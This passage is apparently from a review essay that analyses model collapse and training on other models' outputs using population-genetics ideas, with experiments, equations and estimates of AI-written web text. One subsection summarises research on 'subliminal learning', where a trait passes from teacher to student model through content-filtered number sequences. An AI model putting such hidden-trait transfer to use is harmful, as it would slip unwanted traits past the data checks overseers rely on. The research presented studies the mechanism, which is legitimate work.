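*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) is the closest experimental test of exchange between models. Its framework is based on what developers have published about their training data. Several model families learned from the same sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and new versions tend to reuse old data and add freshly scraped pages. In the framework, each company therefore trains on real text that every company has, real text that only it has, and a public pool of generated text to which all the companies' latest models contribute equally. No company sees another's private data, but each sees text from models trained on that data.

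Knowledge can pass between companies in this way. Suppose, for example, that the number of newts in a pond depends on its area and depth. One company has records of ponds that differ only in area, and another has records of ponds that differ only in depth. Each company's model learns the correct effect of one factor and nothing about the other, then publishes predictions for the kind of pond it knows. When the first company retrains its model, the data include the other model's predicted newt counts for ponds of different depths, so its model learns the effect of depth without seeing the other company's records. After the second company retrains in the same way, both models contain the same two effects.

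Vu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. Each model's expected estimate is a weighted combination of the estimates that the public data and each company's private data would give separately. The weights on other companies' private data start at zero and become positive through exchange, and models become identical when their weights match. Under suitable conditions, errors caused by missing data vanish over the rounds. If no real data stays in the mix, the errors grow with every round, as they did under replacement. In a case they calculated with four companies, the models were most accurate when half of the update data was generated and the other half was split equally between public and private real data.

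In this theory, the models become more alike because they all approach the one correct answer. Text usually has no single correct phrasing, so converging in the same way could remove legitimate ways of writing.

Vu and colleagues then fine-tuned pairs of language models, using OPT-350m and versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair had science questions as its private data, the other had school mathematics problems, and both had a collection of books as public data. In every generation, each model trained on 12,500 examples and then continued prompts from its own private set to supply the shared pool. The team recorded the loss, the average penalty for predicting a token badly, on both subjects. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter models after 15 generations, with the real data split equally between public and private:

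| Measure | At the start | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity of the two models' answers to science prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

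When half the training data was model-generated, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, or from a perplexity of about 7.4 to 4.1. Each model's loss on its own subject barely changed. When the models did not exchange text, each got worse at the other's subject as it specialised. The 3-billion-parameter models and groups of three models gave similar results.

Their answers to the same prompts also became more alike, as gene flow predicts. On the science prompts, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the measuring program detects no difference in meaning. On passages from the shared books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 even without any exchange, so a common corpus alone makes models more alike.

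Vu and colleagues did not measure variety within each model. The lower loss shows that the science model acquired some mathematics, much as a native population acquires an allele, but a model can predict mathematics better and still give fewer different answers to an open question. The similarity scores don't measure variety either, since two models could share a wide or a narrow range of answers. The closest evidence is a map of the models' answers, in which science, mathematics and book passages formed separate clusters when half the data was generated, but blurred together at other proportions. The team interpreted the blurring as a sign of generic answers. Testing the prediction about variety would require asking each model the same open questions many times, before and after the exchange, and comparing the heterozygosity of its answers.

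### How many sources, and how different

If exchanging text supplies what a model lacks, text from five models should do less harm than the same amount from one. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Every generation trained fresh copies of GPT-2 on 2,000 passages, and Wang varied only the number of models that wrote them. After seven rounds of retraining on entirely synthetic passages, perplexity had risen 87.6 points more than in a control trained on human text when one model wrote the passages, and 85.6 points more when three or five did. The 2-point difference could be chance, since it is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.068). When half the passages were human, the rise was 2.20 points with one source and 2.18 with five.

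Drift predicts almost no difference between one source and five in this design. The sources were copies of GPT-2 that differed in their random seeds, and after the first round they all trained on the same pool. Their F_ST was probably close to zero, so five of them writing 400 passages each would draw from nearly the same distribution as one model writing 2,000. Wang concludes that reducing the synthetic share of a corpus matters much more than diversifying its sources. The experiment supports that conclusion for near-identical sources but provides little evidence about sources as different as a science model and a mathematics model.

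Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found a larger benefit from having more models. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled all the models' output and divided it equally among them again. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but then its perplexity rose sharply. Over all ten rounds, a group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly, because each model had seen so little text, but improved over time. With a larger model, the group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real Wikipedia text narrowed the gaps between groups but did not change the pattern.

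The models in this experiment had each learned from different text, so some of the benefit may come from the kind of exchange that Vu and colleagues observed. But the amount of text per model also changed. With 16 models, each trained on a sixteenth of the data in every round and so moved less from its pretrained state, which Le's experiments suggest can act as a reserve of rare words. Hodel and West argue that training on less text helps once the text is poor. Their further checks found that neither the amount of data nor the number of models could fully explain the results by itself.

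Slower drift is an unlikely explanation. The shared pool held the same number of samples in every group, so by the Wright-Fisher arithmetic it should lose variety at about the same rate whether one model wrote it or sixteen did. Hodel and West also measured perplexity rather than variety, and they generated text by beam search, which is biased against rare forms.

### Where researchers measured variety

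Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, measured variety as how far apart in meaning 250 of a model's texts were. In each of 20 generations, they picked one of four small base models at random, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. They trained it on 4,000 texts from an accumulating pool, then added its output and some new human text to the pool. On tweets, variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new text was synthetic. It fell more at an eighth and at a quarter, and the fall was about the same size at every share from a half upwards.

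Text from four families therefore did not prevent narrowing. Every chain drew on all four, so the experiment cannot show whether one family alone would have done worse. Only one model wrote the text in each generation, so the design is closer to a single line with changing members than to several populations that exchange migrants.

The losses also depended on the kind of text. One collection of Reddit posts lost much of its variety, while another collection and tweets by US senators lost little. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia text together, the features of the human text on one platform rarely predicted losses on another. Only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed between platforms. A single model trained on all three may therefore behave more like three ponds with little exchange than like one well-mixed population. If so, a donor model's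 tweets would do little to widen or narrow the range of the trained model's encyclopedia articles.

Variety fell even faster in the simulation in *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The simulated internet began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrency. In each of 60 rounds, three chatbots, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each read a random half of the posts, wrote 40 one-sentence answers to a question about Bitcoin's prospects and published one of them. By the end, the chatbots had written 90 per cent of the posts.

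At first, the chatbots discussed different topics, including the price, interest rates and the companies adopting Bitcoin. In the final round, all three sentences combined mainstream adoption, institutional integration and regulation with concerns about volatility and security. A measure of the distance between the chatbots' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, and each chatbot's 40 answers went from widely scattered to clustered almost at a single point.

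Gene flow predicts that the chatbots grow more alike, but not that each one loses variety. The set-up may explain the discrepancy, because the chatbots were not retrained and only read posts before answering. A one-sentence answer to ten or a hundred posts is effectively a summary, which keeps what the posts have in common and discards the rest. Gilestro compares the averaging of models' outputs to blending inheritance, the rejected nineteenth-century theory that offspring are an average of their parents. Under blending, variety shrinks rapidly even in a large population, which real inheritance avoids because genes pass on whole. The chatbots' weights never changed, so they would presumably recover their original range if the posts were deleted.

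### Contamination as an epidemic

Wang's GPT-2 experiments accompany a rival account, in which contamination spreads like a disease between two populations, one of text corpora and one of models. Each corpus or model is clean, contaminated, or cleaned after contamination. Contaminated models infect corpora at rate β_D, and contaminated corpora infect models at rate β_M. Filtering cleans corpora at rate γ_D, and retraining on clean data cleans models at rate γ_M. Old corpora and models drop out of use at rates μ_D and μ_M. The resulting reproduction number, roughly the number of new cases that each case causes, is

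R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

Contamination dies out if the basic reproduction number, R₀, is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. Wang's baseline rates give an R₀ of 2.62. The monthly rates are 0.216 and 0.340 for infection, 0.099 and 0.060 for cleaning, and 0.02 and 0.03 for dropping out. By analogy with vaccination, contamination would die out if about 62 per cent of corpora and models were protected.

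The model treats contamination as all or nothing, although corpora contain synthetic text in every proportion. It also assumes that all corpora and models mix evenly. When Wang simulated a network in which a few models produced most of the text, the equations accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation, compared with about 97 per cent in an evenly mixed network. The rates are rough estimates. For example, the infection rate for corpora comes from six values for the share of AI text on the web, the last of which is a projection. Wang presents the results as illustrative scenarios rather than measurements.

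In the epidemic model, contamination disappears once enough synthetic text is filtered out, whereas in the genetic model no level is safe. Wang's single-source runs on Wikipedia text fit the genetic model somewhat better. After seven rounds, perplexity exceeded the control's by 0.9 points with a quarter of the text synthetic, 2.4 with half, 5.1 with three quarters and 93.5 with all of it. Even a small, steady supply of human text prevented most of the damage, as immigration does, but perplexity was still rising slowly in the mixed runs. Wang does not claim to have found a threshold in these data.

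The epidemic model also can't represent a benefit, such as a science model learning mathematics from another model's output, because every contact with synthetic text either does nothing or infects the model exposed to it. To allow for several sources, Wang adds the assumption that more sources slow transmission. That assumption doesn't follow from the equations, and the GPT-2 runs supported it only weakly.

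Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, drop the assumption of even mixing and map which models learn from which sources. A source is stable if it is not being trained, whether it is a body of real data or a model that its developer no longer updates. A model's error stays under control if everything it learns from traces back, directly or through other models, to a stable source. A model that learns only from itself collapses, which for Wu and colleagues means that its error becomes much larger than if it had trained on the same amount of real data.

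A good source does not always protect a model from a bad one. In one example, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from an isolated model trained only on its own output. If it takes half its data from each, it inherits about a quarter of the isolated model's squared error, which grows without limit. The loss of variety is more limited, because variety cannot fall below zero. Suppose the isolated model now writes only "pond" and the stable source still gives "pond", "ditch" and "tarn" at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model trained on equal parts of each would still use all three words, but its H would be about 0.27, compared with 0.46 for the stable source alone.

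### One dominant donor

Vu and colleagues concede that their framework would no longer apply if a single company's model wrote most of the synthetic text online. They cite market estimates for January 2025 of 340 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 80 million for Google's Gemini, 11 million for Microsoft's Copilot and 2 million for Anthropic's Claude. Hodel and West measure the diversity of a group of models as the number of equally popular models that would be equally diverse. By that measure, these four products are equivalent to about 1.9 equally popular ones. The estimates are old, and the number of users is a poor proxy for the amount of text, but they are a reason to examine whether one company's model dominates.

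The Ryman-Laikre formula for hatcheries seems suited to the problem because it describes a few parents producing too many of the young. If one model writes half of a corpus, a million people write the rest, and we treat the model as a single captive parent, then 1/Ne = 0.25/1 + 0.25/1,000,000, and the effective population size (Ne) is about 4. The corpus would lose an eighth of its variety every generation. If the model wrote only a tenth of the corpus, the effective size would be about 100.

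This calculation wrongly treats a model as a single parent. A salmon's young can inherit only its two copies of each gene, however many young it has, whereas a model draws every sentence afresh from its learned distribution. If the model gives "tarn" a probability of 0.1 as the last word of a sentence about newts, a tenth of those sentences will end in "tarn" on average, whether it writes ten or ten million.

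Gilestro's framework correctly treats the samples a model learned from as the counterpart of the parents. The probability that two of the model's outputs descend from the same training sample is about 1/n, where n is the number of samples. For two young salmon from Nc parents, the corresponding probability is 1/(2Nc), so a model trained on a million independent samples counts as 500,000 parents. Putting that figure in the formula gives an effective size of about 1.3 million, slightly more than the one million that human authors would provide alone.

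A dominant model can still narrow a corpus if its own range is narrow. A population founded by five randomly chosen animals keeps, on average, 90 per cent of the source population's heterozygosity, because founding loses a fraction 1/(2 × 5) of it. A model whose output has 90 per cent of the heterozygosity of human text therefore counts as five parents in the formula, and if it supplies half the corpus, the effective size is about 20. In the extreme case, a model that always gives its most likely answer to a question is close to a single parent.

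Even this version holds for only one round. A hatchery draws new parents from the river each generation, so it loses different alleles each time and the losses accumulate. A model that stays in use leaves out the same things each time, so the simple recursion for gene flow describes it better. Suppose the dominant model never writes "tarn" and supplies half of every new corpus. If people write the other half and use the word as often as before, its frequency falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and stays there. If the other half comes from the recipient's own earlier output, the frequency halves every generation and is about 0.0001 after ten. The outcome depends more on the donor's frequencies and on what fills the rest of the corpus than on how few donors there are.

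### Distillation as deliberate gene flow

Developers who distil one model into another choose the donor model, how much text to take from it and on what subject. This makes them more like the managers who brought Texas pumas to Florida than like salmon farmers whose fish escape through torn nets. Vu and colleagues quote some of these developers. The makers of the Jamba models report "heavy use of synthetic data" in fine-tuning, and the report on Microsoft's Phi-3 lists model-generated text among its pretraining data. Neither quotation identifies the models that wrote the text, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of it came from the same donors.

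A few sources seem to dominate public models. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, but Gilestro reports that most public models are fine-tuned versions, distillations or mergers of a few foundation models. Geneticists would distinguish fine-tuning from distillation. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it resembles its siblings through common descent. A distilled model may have a different ancestor and acquire the resemblance through gene flow. Both processes make models more alike, but only distillation can give a model something its ancestors lacked.

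In the theory of Wu and colleagues, a donor model that no longer changes is a stable source, so the students trained on it do not collapse. They can still become more alike and lose whatever the donor lacks, and an error-based measure of collapse might not detect this. The Florida managers released pumas only once, but a developer can distil from the latest popular model every time it builds a new one, and so can its competitors.

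*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites three studies for the claim that student models inherit and amplify their teacher's lack of diversity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaffelder and Gatt, who found that models become more fragile when their synthetic data come from a few sources instead of many.

Gene flow explains how a student model inherits its teacher's narrowness, but not how the student could become even narrower. A student that learned only from its teacher would have the teacher's variety, minus a sampling loss that is tiny for a large training set. If it ends up narrower than that, it must lose variety in the copying itself, for example because the network favours common answers, as Gilestro's image generator favoured common shapes.

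## Whether a model copies text as an organism copies genes

An organism inherits an allele whole or not at all. The equations for drift and gene flow depend on this, because they let an allele's frequency change only through chance or migration. A language model instead adjusts its weights until they predict its training text well, and it can then write phrases that appear nowhere in that text and leave out others that were common there. If this kind of copying changes how often phrases occur, the genetic equations may predict the right outcome at the wrong speed, or they may predict change in the wrong direction.

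### Whole items and averages

Biologists once had a similar dispute about heredity. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory. He argued that if offspring were an average of their parents, each cross would halve a rare favourable variant, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten crosses. Mendel's discovery that parents pass on discrete units resolved this objection. Gilestro sees the same dilution when a student model learns from the pooled output of several parent models.

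Pooling also dilutes alleles, but it leaves each copy intact. Suppose half the web pages about a pond give its depth as 40 centimetres and the other half as 80. A model that answers 40 half the time and 80 the other half has kept both figures, and its heterozygosity, H, is 0.5. A model that always answers 60 has blended them into a figure that appears on none of the pages, and its H is 0.

Next-token training favours the first outcome, because it pulls a model towards the frequencies in its training text. Blending occurs when a model condenses many texts into one, as the chatbots did with posts about Bitcoin. Ordinary training on model text is therefore more like inheriting whole alleles than blending, although real networks do not reproduce frequencies exactly.

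### Smoothing and sharpening

Gilestro measured how far networks depart from exact copying by running them through the same generational loop as the drift equations. Two networks that generate sequences smoothed their data, giving some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. The network that drew handwritten digits sharpened its data, giving extra probability to the most common kinds, and lost variety faster than drift predicts.

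Smoothing acts like mutation, which can bring back an allele a population has lost. Suppose "tarn" is missing from the 20 samples that follow "The newt lives in a". An exact copier would never write it again. A smoothing network might divide 1 per cent of its probability evenly among "pond", "ditch" and "tarn", which gives "tarn" a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the next 20 samples. H then settles at an average of about 0.18 instead of 0.

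The variety that smoothing preserves may differ from the variety people had. In this example, each word ends up with a third of the probability when averaged over many lines, because only the network's uniform guess has a lasting influence. A real network spreads probability over thousands of words, most of them wrong in this sentence. Gilestro found that counting the surviving kinds overstates the health of a smoothing network. In one network, the count did not rise steadily as real data increased, although the distance between the learned and true distributions fell steadily.

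Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one setting to the drift model, a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. The estimate of how much extra real data sharpening requires is less secure. The digit network needed about 10 per cent real data, compared with 5 per cent in the exact model, and Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening. But the 10 per cent figure is for keeping all thirty kinds of digit, while the 5 per cent figure is for keeping 95 per cent of H. Percentages from training sets of different sizes are also not comparable under Gilestro's own rule that the number of real samples matters, not their share.

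Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest words when it writes. To apply a temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and rescaling gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. If each new model learns these frequencies exactly and also writes at T = 0.5, the squaring repeats:

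| Generation | "pond" | "ditch" | "tarn" | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | 0.0000002 | 0.0001 |

This calculation involves no sampling error, so a larger corpus would not slow the loss. Sharpening makes every line end with only "pond", whereas drift would leave about 10 lines in 100 with only "tarn" and make the lines grow apart. Sharpening removes variety within each model without creating differences between models, so F_ST stays near 0. Unlike drift, it can therefore explain why models that never exchange text might come to sound alike.

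At temperature T = 0, a model always chooses its most likely word. Riis proves that a corpus can keep some variety even then, as long as no two texts continue the same context differently. For example, the corpus could contain sentences placing newts in ponds and toads in ditches, but no sentence about newts could end in "ditch".

### Narrow before any reuse

A model's output can be much narrower than its human sources before any other model learns from it. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared human and model-written reviews of 742 books. They took ten reviews of each book from the website Goodreads, whose reviews were probably in the models' training data, and asked each model for ten more. A classifier then scored the reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). These are the shares of books whose average score was above 0.95:

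| Who wrote the reviews | Share of books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 after pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, which is Llama-2 trained further on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which is Llama-2 tuned on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The pretrained model stayed close to its human sources, as the assumption of neutral copying requires. Most of the narrowing came later, when developers trained the models towards answers that people prefer. This is selection in the genetic sense, like breeding farmed salmon for commercial traits before any fish escape. When such a model's reviews reach the web, their frequencies already differ greatly from those of human reviews, so F_ST between the two stocks is well above 0 from the start.

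Changing how the model samples did not undo the selection. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person reduced its share from 82.1 to 58.1 per cent, still far above the human figure. Raising the temperature helped a little, but at T = 1.5, with no limit on unlikely words, only about half of its reviews were coherent. A temperature above 1 flattens all the probabilities, so it brings back nonsense along with the rare opinions.

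Selection also had benefits. On 100 easy programming problems, code from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet was more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution, and it ran faster, though it used a narrower range of algorithms. Losing wrong programs would harm few users, but the selection that removes them also removes unfavourable opinions of a book.

### Publication as selection

People and programs also select among texts between generations, by publishing only some drafts and keeping only some pages. In Riis's equation for this selection, a word's new share is its old share times the rate at which publishers accept texts containing it, divided by the average acceptance rate. Population geneticists use the same equation for selection, with fitness in place of acceptance.

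Suppose editors accept every sentence that ends in "tarn", 80 per cent of those that end in "ditch" and 60 per cent of those that end in "pond". The average acceptance rate is 0.68, so "tarn" rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.68, or about 0.15, and H rises from 0.46 to 0.54. After four rounds "tarn" is more common than "pond". If the editors' preference never changes, "tarn" eventually becomes the only word, and the variety gained at first is lost. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* cites a supporting result by Ferbach and colleagues, in which models converge on the highest-scoring outputs and lose diversity when people curate their output by a fixed reward. A lasting gain in variety requires editors to favour whichever word is currently rare.

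Drift cannot distinguish misspellings from rare words. Riis added misspellings to Jane Austen's novels and ran the neutral loop on the text. The misspellings became rarer, but so did Austen's own rare words, because drift removes whatever is infrequent. A filter that checks spelling could remove the misspellings and keep the rare words.

### What happens to patterns

Selection can also affect structure that word frequencies do not capture. Imagine an endless text that repeats 0011. A model that sees only the previous symbol learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so it writes them at random. Its output is still half 0s and half 1s, but the repeating pattern is gone. The original contains four different blocks of three symbols (001, 011, 110 and 100), while the output contains all eight possible blocks, which raises the H of the blocks from 0.75 to 0.875. Recombination, the reshuffling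 of genes in each generation, similarly breaks up combinations of alleles without changing how common each allele is.

Riis measures this loss as the number of extra bits needed to encode a block of the real text with the model's probabilities. Each block needs 2 bits when four are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are, so the gap here is 1 bit. A gap of zero means a model with a short memory can reproduce everything in the corpus.

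Riis's second theorem concerns writers who can look further ahead than this short memory allows. If they publish whatever they generate, the possible end states are exactly the corpora with a gap of zero, where looking ahead brings no advantage because the text has no deeper pattern to find. If they instead publish according to quality or correctness, and meeting that standard requires patterns the short memory cannot produce, the gap stays above zero.

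In a matched calculation with an alphabet of five symbols, the models had a memory of two symbols and the publishers worked with blocks of five. After 40 generations, the gap was below 0.00001 bits when publishers recycled the existing text, but it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, when they applied a standard.

The calculation shows that deep structure can persist, but it is weak evidence that filtering model output would preserve it. In the run with a standard, 80 per cent of each new corpus came from a fixed collection of preferred blocks, which did not depend on anything the models had written. This is closer to steady immigration from an unchanging source than to selection among model outputs. When Riis did filter a model's own output, in the loop on Conan Doyle's fiction, the program favoured words that the model could follow with at least five more without falling back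 to a shorter context. The model used its longer context for more of the text, and its writing became more repetitive.

The value of a filter also depends on what later models need to learn. A corpus of finished proofs and working programs shows a model correct results, but Riis points out that it may teach less about debugging or searching for a proof, because the filter has removed the failed attempts.

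### Imperfect checkers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether filtering model output can prevent the harm from training on it. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices. When the network chose the most likely option at each step, its answer was right to within 1 per cent on 20.2 per cent of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right on 60.4 per cent of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was right on only 19.2 per cent. The network could therefore produce many correct answers that it did not rank first, much as a population carries alleles that selection has not yet favoured.

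A checker does not need to be perfect to bring out those answers. Feng and colleagues analyse questions with two possible answers. Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers are wrong, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, so p must be below φ/(φ + ψ). With no checker, the limit is 50 per cent. A checker that keeps 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 75 per cent. With unlimited data, the next model is always right if p is below the limit and always wrong if p is above it.

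Models trained on checked data from the eigenvalue network and from Llama-2's news summaries outperformed the original generators, while models trained on unchecked data performed worse than the generators. A more capable checker did not always help, as Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting among Llama-2's summaries.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* describes an image network trained on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained repeatedly on its own output. After 40 rounds in which a checker vetted that output, the network's digits looked comparable to those of a network trained on all 60,000 originals. Without the checker, they degraded badly. The checker supplied information that the 500 digits lacked, so it partly substituted for new human examples.

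For linear regression, the paper proves that this help is limited, because the models eventually converge on the checker's own estimate. Suppose a checker takes the average newt to be 9 centimetres long when it is really 10, and accepts any figure close enough to 9. Early rounds may improve a poor model, because the checker rejects wild guesses, but in the long run the model's average settles at 9. A stricter checker only brings it there sooner. If every developer used the same checker, all their models would share its mistake.

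Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a network to do the filtering and report that it prevents collapse without ever-larger datasets. They tested it only on simple simulated distributions. Their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks towards zero over the rounds, which would not happen if the sample size stayed constant. The proof therefore supports growing the dataset more slowly, but not keeping it the same size.

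### Barriers and hidden traits

Mate choice and sterile offspring can limit gene flow between animal populations, but nothing similar stops a model from training on another model's text in any language it can process. Developers can create a barrier by filtering out synthetic pages. Natural selection also does not remove a model trained on a bad mixture of sources, so a developer has to notice the fault and discard the model.

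One form of transmission does seem to require kinship. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any references to owls and train a student model on the rest, and the student prefers owls too. This "subliminal learning" happens mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

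Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the model's internal activity, which can be represented as a list of numbers at each step. The instruction to love owls shifts these numbers in roughly the same way at every step, which slightly changes the digits the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same model can best imitate those digits by learning the same shift, which also makes it prefer owls. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, the effect almost disappeared. A different model represents concepts differently, so learning to imitate the digits does not make it prefer owls. For instance, adding OLMo's shift for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

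*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer of traits from teacher models to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Hiding those tokens during training mostly prevented the transfer.

This may matter little for contaminated corpora. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect vanished when they trained all of the student's weights, and it was weak when the additional set was too small or too large. It also depended on the standing instruction given to the student. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when the instruction matched the one used in training,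 but in 13 per cent with no instruction. The researchers found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with such partial training. It is therefore unlikely to spread traits through web text used in pretraining, and more plausible when developers distil a model into a close relative. In that case, counting the words and facts in the text or checking only its meaning would miss part of what the student inherits.

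### Merging weights

A model trained on another model's text learns only from the other's output and never receives its weights, just as a bird that imitates another's song receives none of its genes. Developers can also combine two models by averaging their weights, which resembles crossing more closely because the merged model inherits from the weights of both parents. Gilestro's experiments with merged models are therefore a better test of whether models have anything like hybrid vigour and outbreeding depression.

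Merging can produce a model better than either parent. Gilestro trained two small image classifiers so that each had forgotten the classes the other knew. Each scored about 50 per cent, and the model made by averaging them scored 95.5 per cent. Sexual reproduction has a comparable advantage, which biologists call the Fisher-Muller effect, because it brings together useful variants that arose in different individuals.

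Averaging can also dilute a skill that only one parent model has, so Jenkin's objection does apply here. On difficult tasks, a model made by averaging three specialist language models scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist alone. Sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. This method preserves every skill but does not produce a single offspring model.

Merges failed when the parents had learned contradictory conventions. Averaging two image classifiers trained on the same pictures with conflicting labels produced a useless model, even after correcting for the arbitrary numbering of their internal units. As Gilestro raised the share of classes with conflicting labels, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97 to 3 per cent. In another test, the parent language models were taught opposite conventions for sorting a list when the question did not give the direction. The parents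 scored 0.23 to 0.25 on these questions, and the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs.

Distance between the parents had no such effect. The two classifiers with complementary skills still merged well after training apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their common ancestor had trained. Language models trained for twelve rounds on separate tasks merged better than those trained for one round. Across 39 pairs of specialists, how often the parents answered the same questions differently predicted the damage moderately well (rank correlation 0.45), but the distance between their weights had no detectable relationship to it.

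The parallel with hybrid failure is incomplete. When two animal populations separate, the number of gene pairs that clash in their hybrids grows with the square of their divergence, although each change was harmless on its own. Gilestro looked for this pattern in neural networks and did not find it. Incompatibility appeared only between parent networks that had been trained to disagree.

Gilestro trained three lines of language models on new skills over six generations. Lines that never merged finished with an accuracy of 0.80, while lines that merged with one another in every generation collapsed to 0.27. Moving the conflicting skills to a later generation did not delay the collapse, so conflict did not fully explain it either. Lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 0.66, and lines that could skip a harmful merge reached 0.79. Biological populations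 can rarely breed with their ancestors or avoid harmful crosses.

### Rate and direction

As a rule of thumb in population genetics, a consistent bias that removes a fraction s of an allele's copies per generation, relative to the alternative allele, outweighs drift once s is well above 1/n. At a temperature of 0.9, "tarn" loses about a fifth of its frequency relative to "pond" in the first generation, which outweighs drift even when n is only 20. With a million samples, a bias of one part in ten thousand would be enough. Random sampling matters less in a larger training set, so smaller distortions in copying or filtering can outweigh it.

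| Departure from neutral copying | Effect on variety within a model | Effect on difference between separate lines | What changes in the genetic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild smoothing | Falls more slowly, and lost forms can return | Grows more slowly | Mainly the rate |
| Strong smoothing | Can rise above that of human text | Stays small | The direction, since frequencies move towards the network's guesses |
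| Sharpening | Falls even with unlimited data | Stays small if the lines start alike | The direction |
| Selection for a fixed standard | Can rise at first, then falls to what the standard allows | Shrinks if all lines share the standard | The direction |
| Selection for whatever is rare | Holds steady or rises | Depends on what each line rewards | The direction |

Gilestro's rule that only the number of human samples matters also fails under sharpening. Suppose people write a tenth of each new corpus and always use "tarn" at a frequency of 0.1, while the model writes the rest at a temperature of 0.5. The word's overall frequency falls to about 0.01 within three generations and stays there. If people write half, it settles at about 0.05. In both cases, people write almost every remaining "tarn" in each generation, so the word's frequency depends on the human share of the corpus.

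## What present corpora and models show

Model-generated text can have already made models similar only if enough of it reached their training data and the similarity does not come from something else they share. Researchers measured the amount of model-generated text and the similarity of models in 2025 and 2026, but they have not yet linked the two.

### How much of the web models have written

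*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. It ran the longest paragraph of each page through Pangram, a commercial program that detects model-written text. The other three estimates use Common Crawl, the starting point for many training corpora. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) checked almost half a million English pages with Open Pangram, a free version of the detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scored 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected the results for detector errors. It estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any web text came from models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites,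 using 15 pages from each.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New pages, by mid-2025, that a model wrote or helped to write | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026, with significant signs of AI authorship | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026, that a model wrote or edited | 24% |
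| He and Govindan | English-language sites, January to July 2026, that are mostly model-written | 20.9% |

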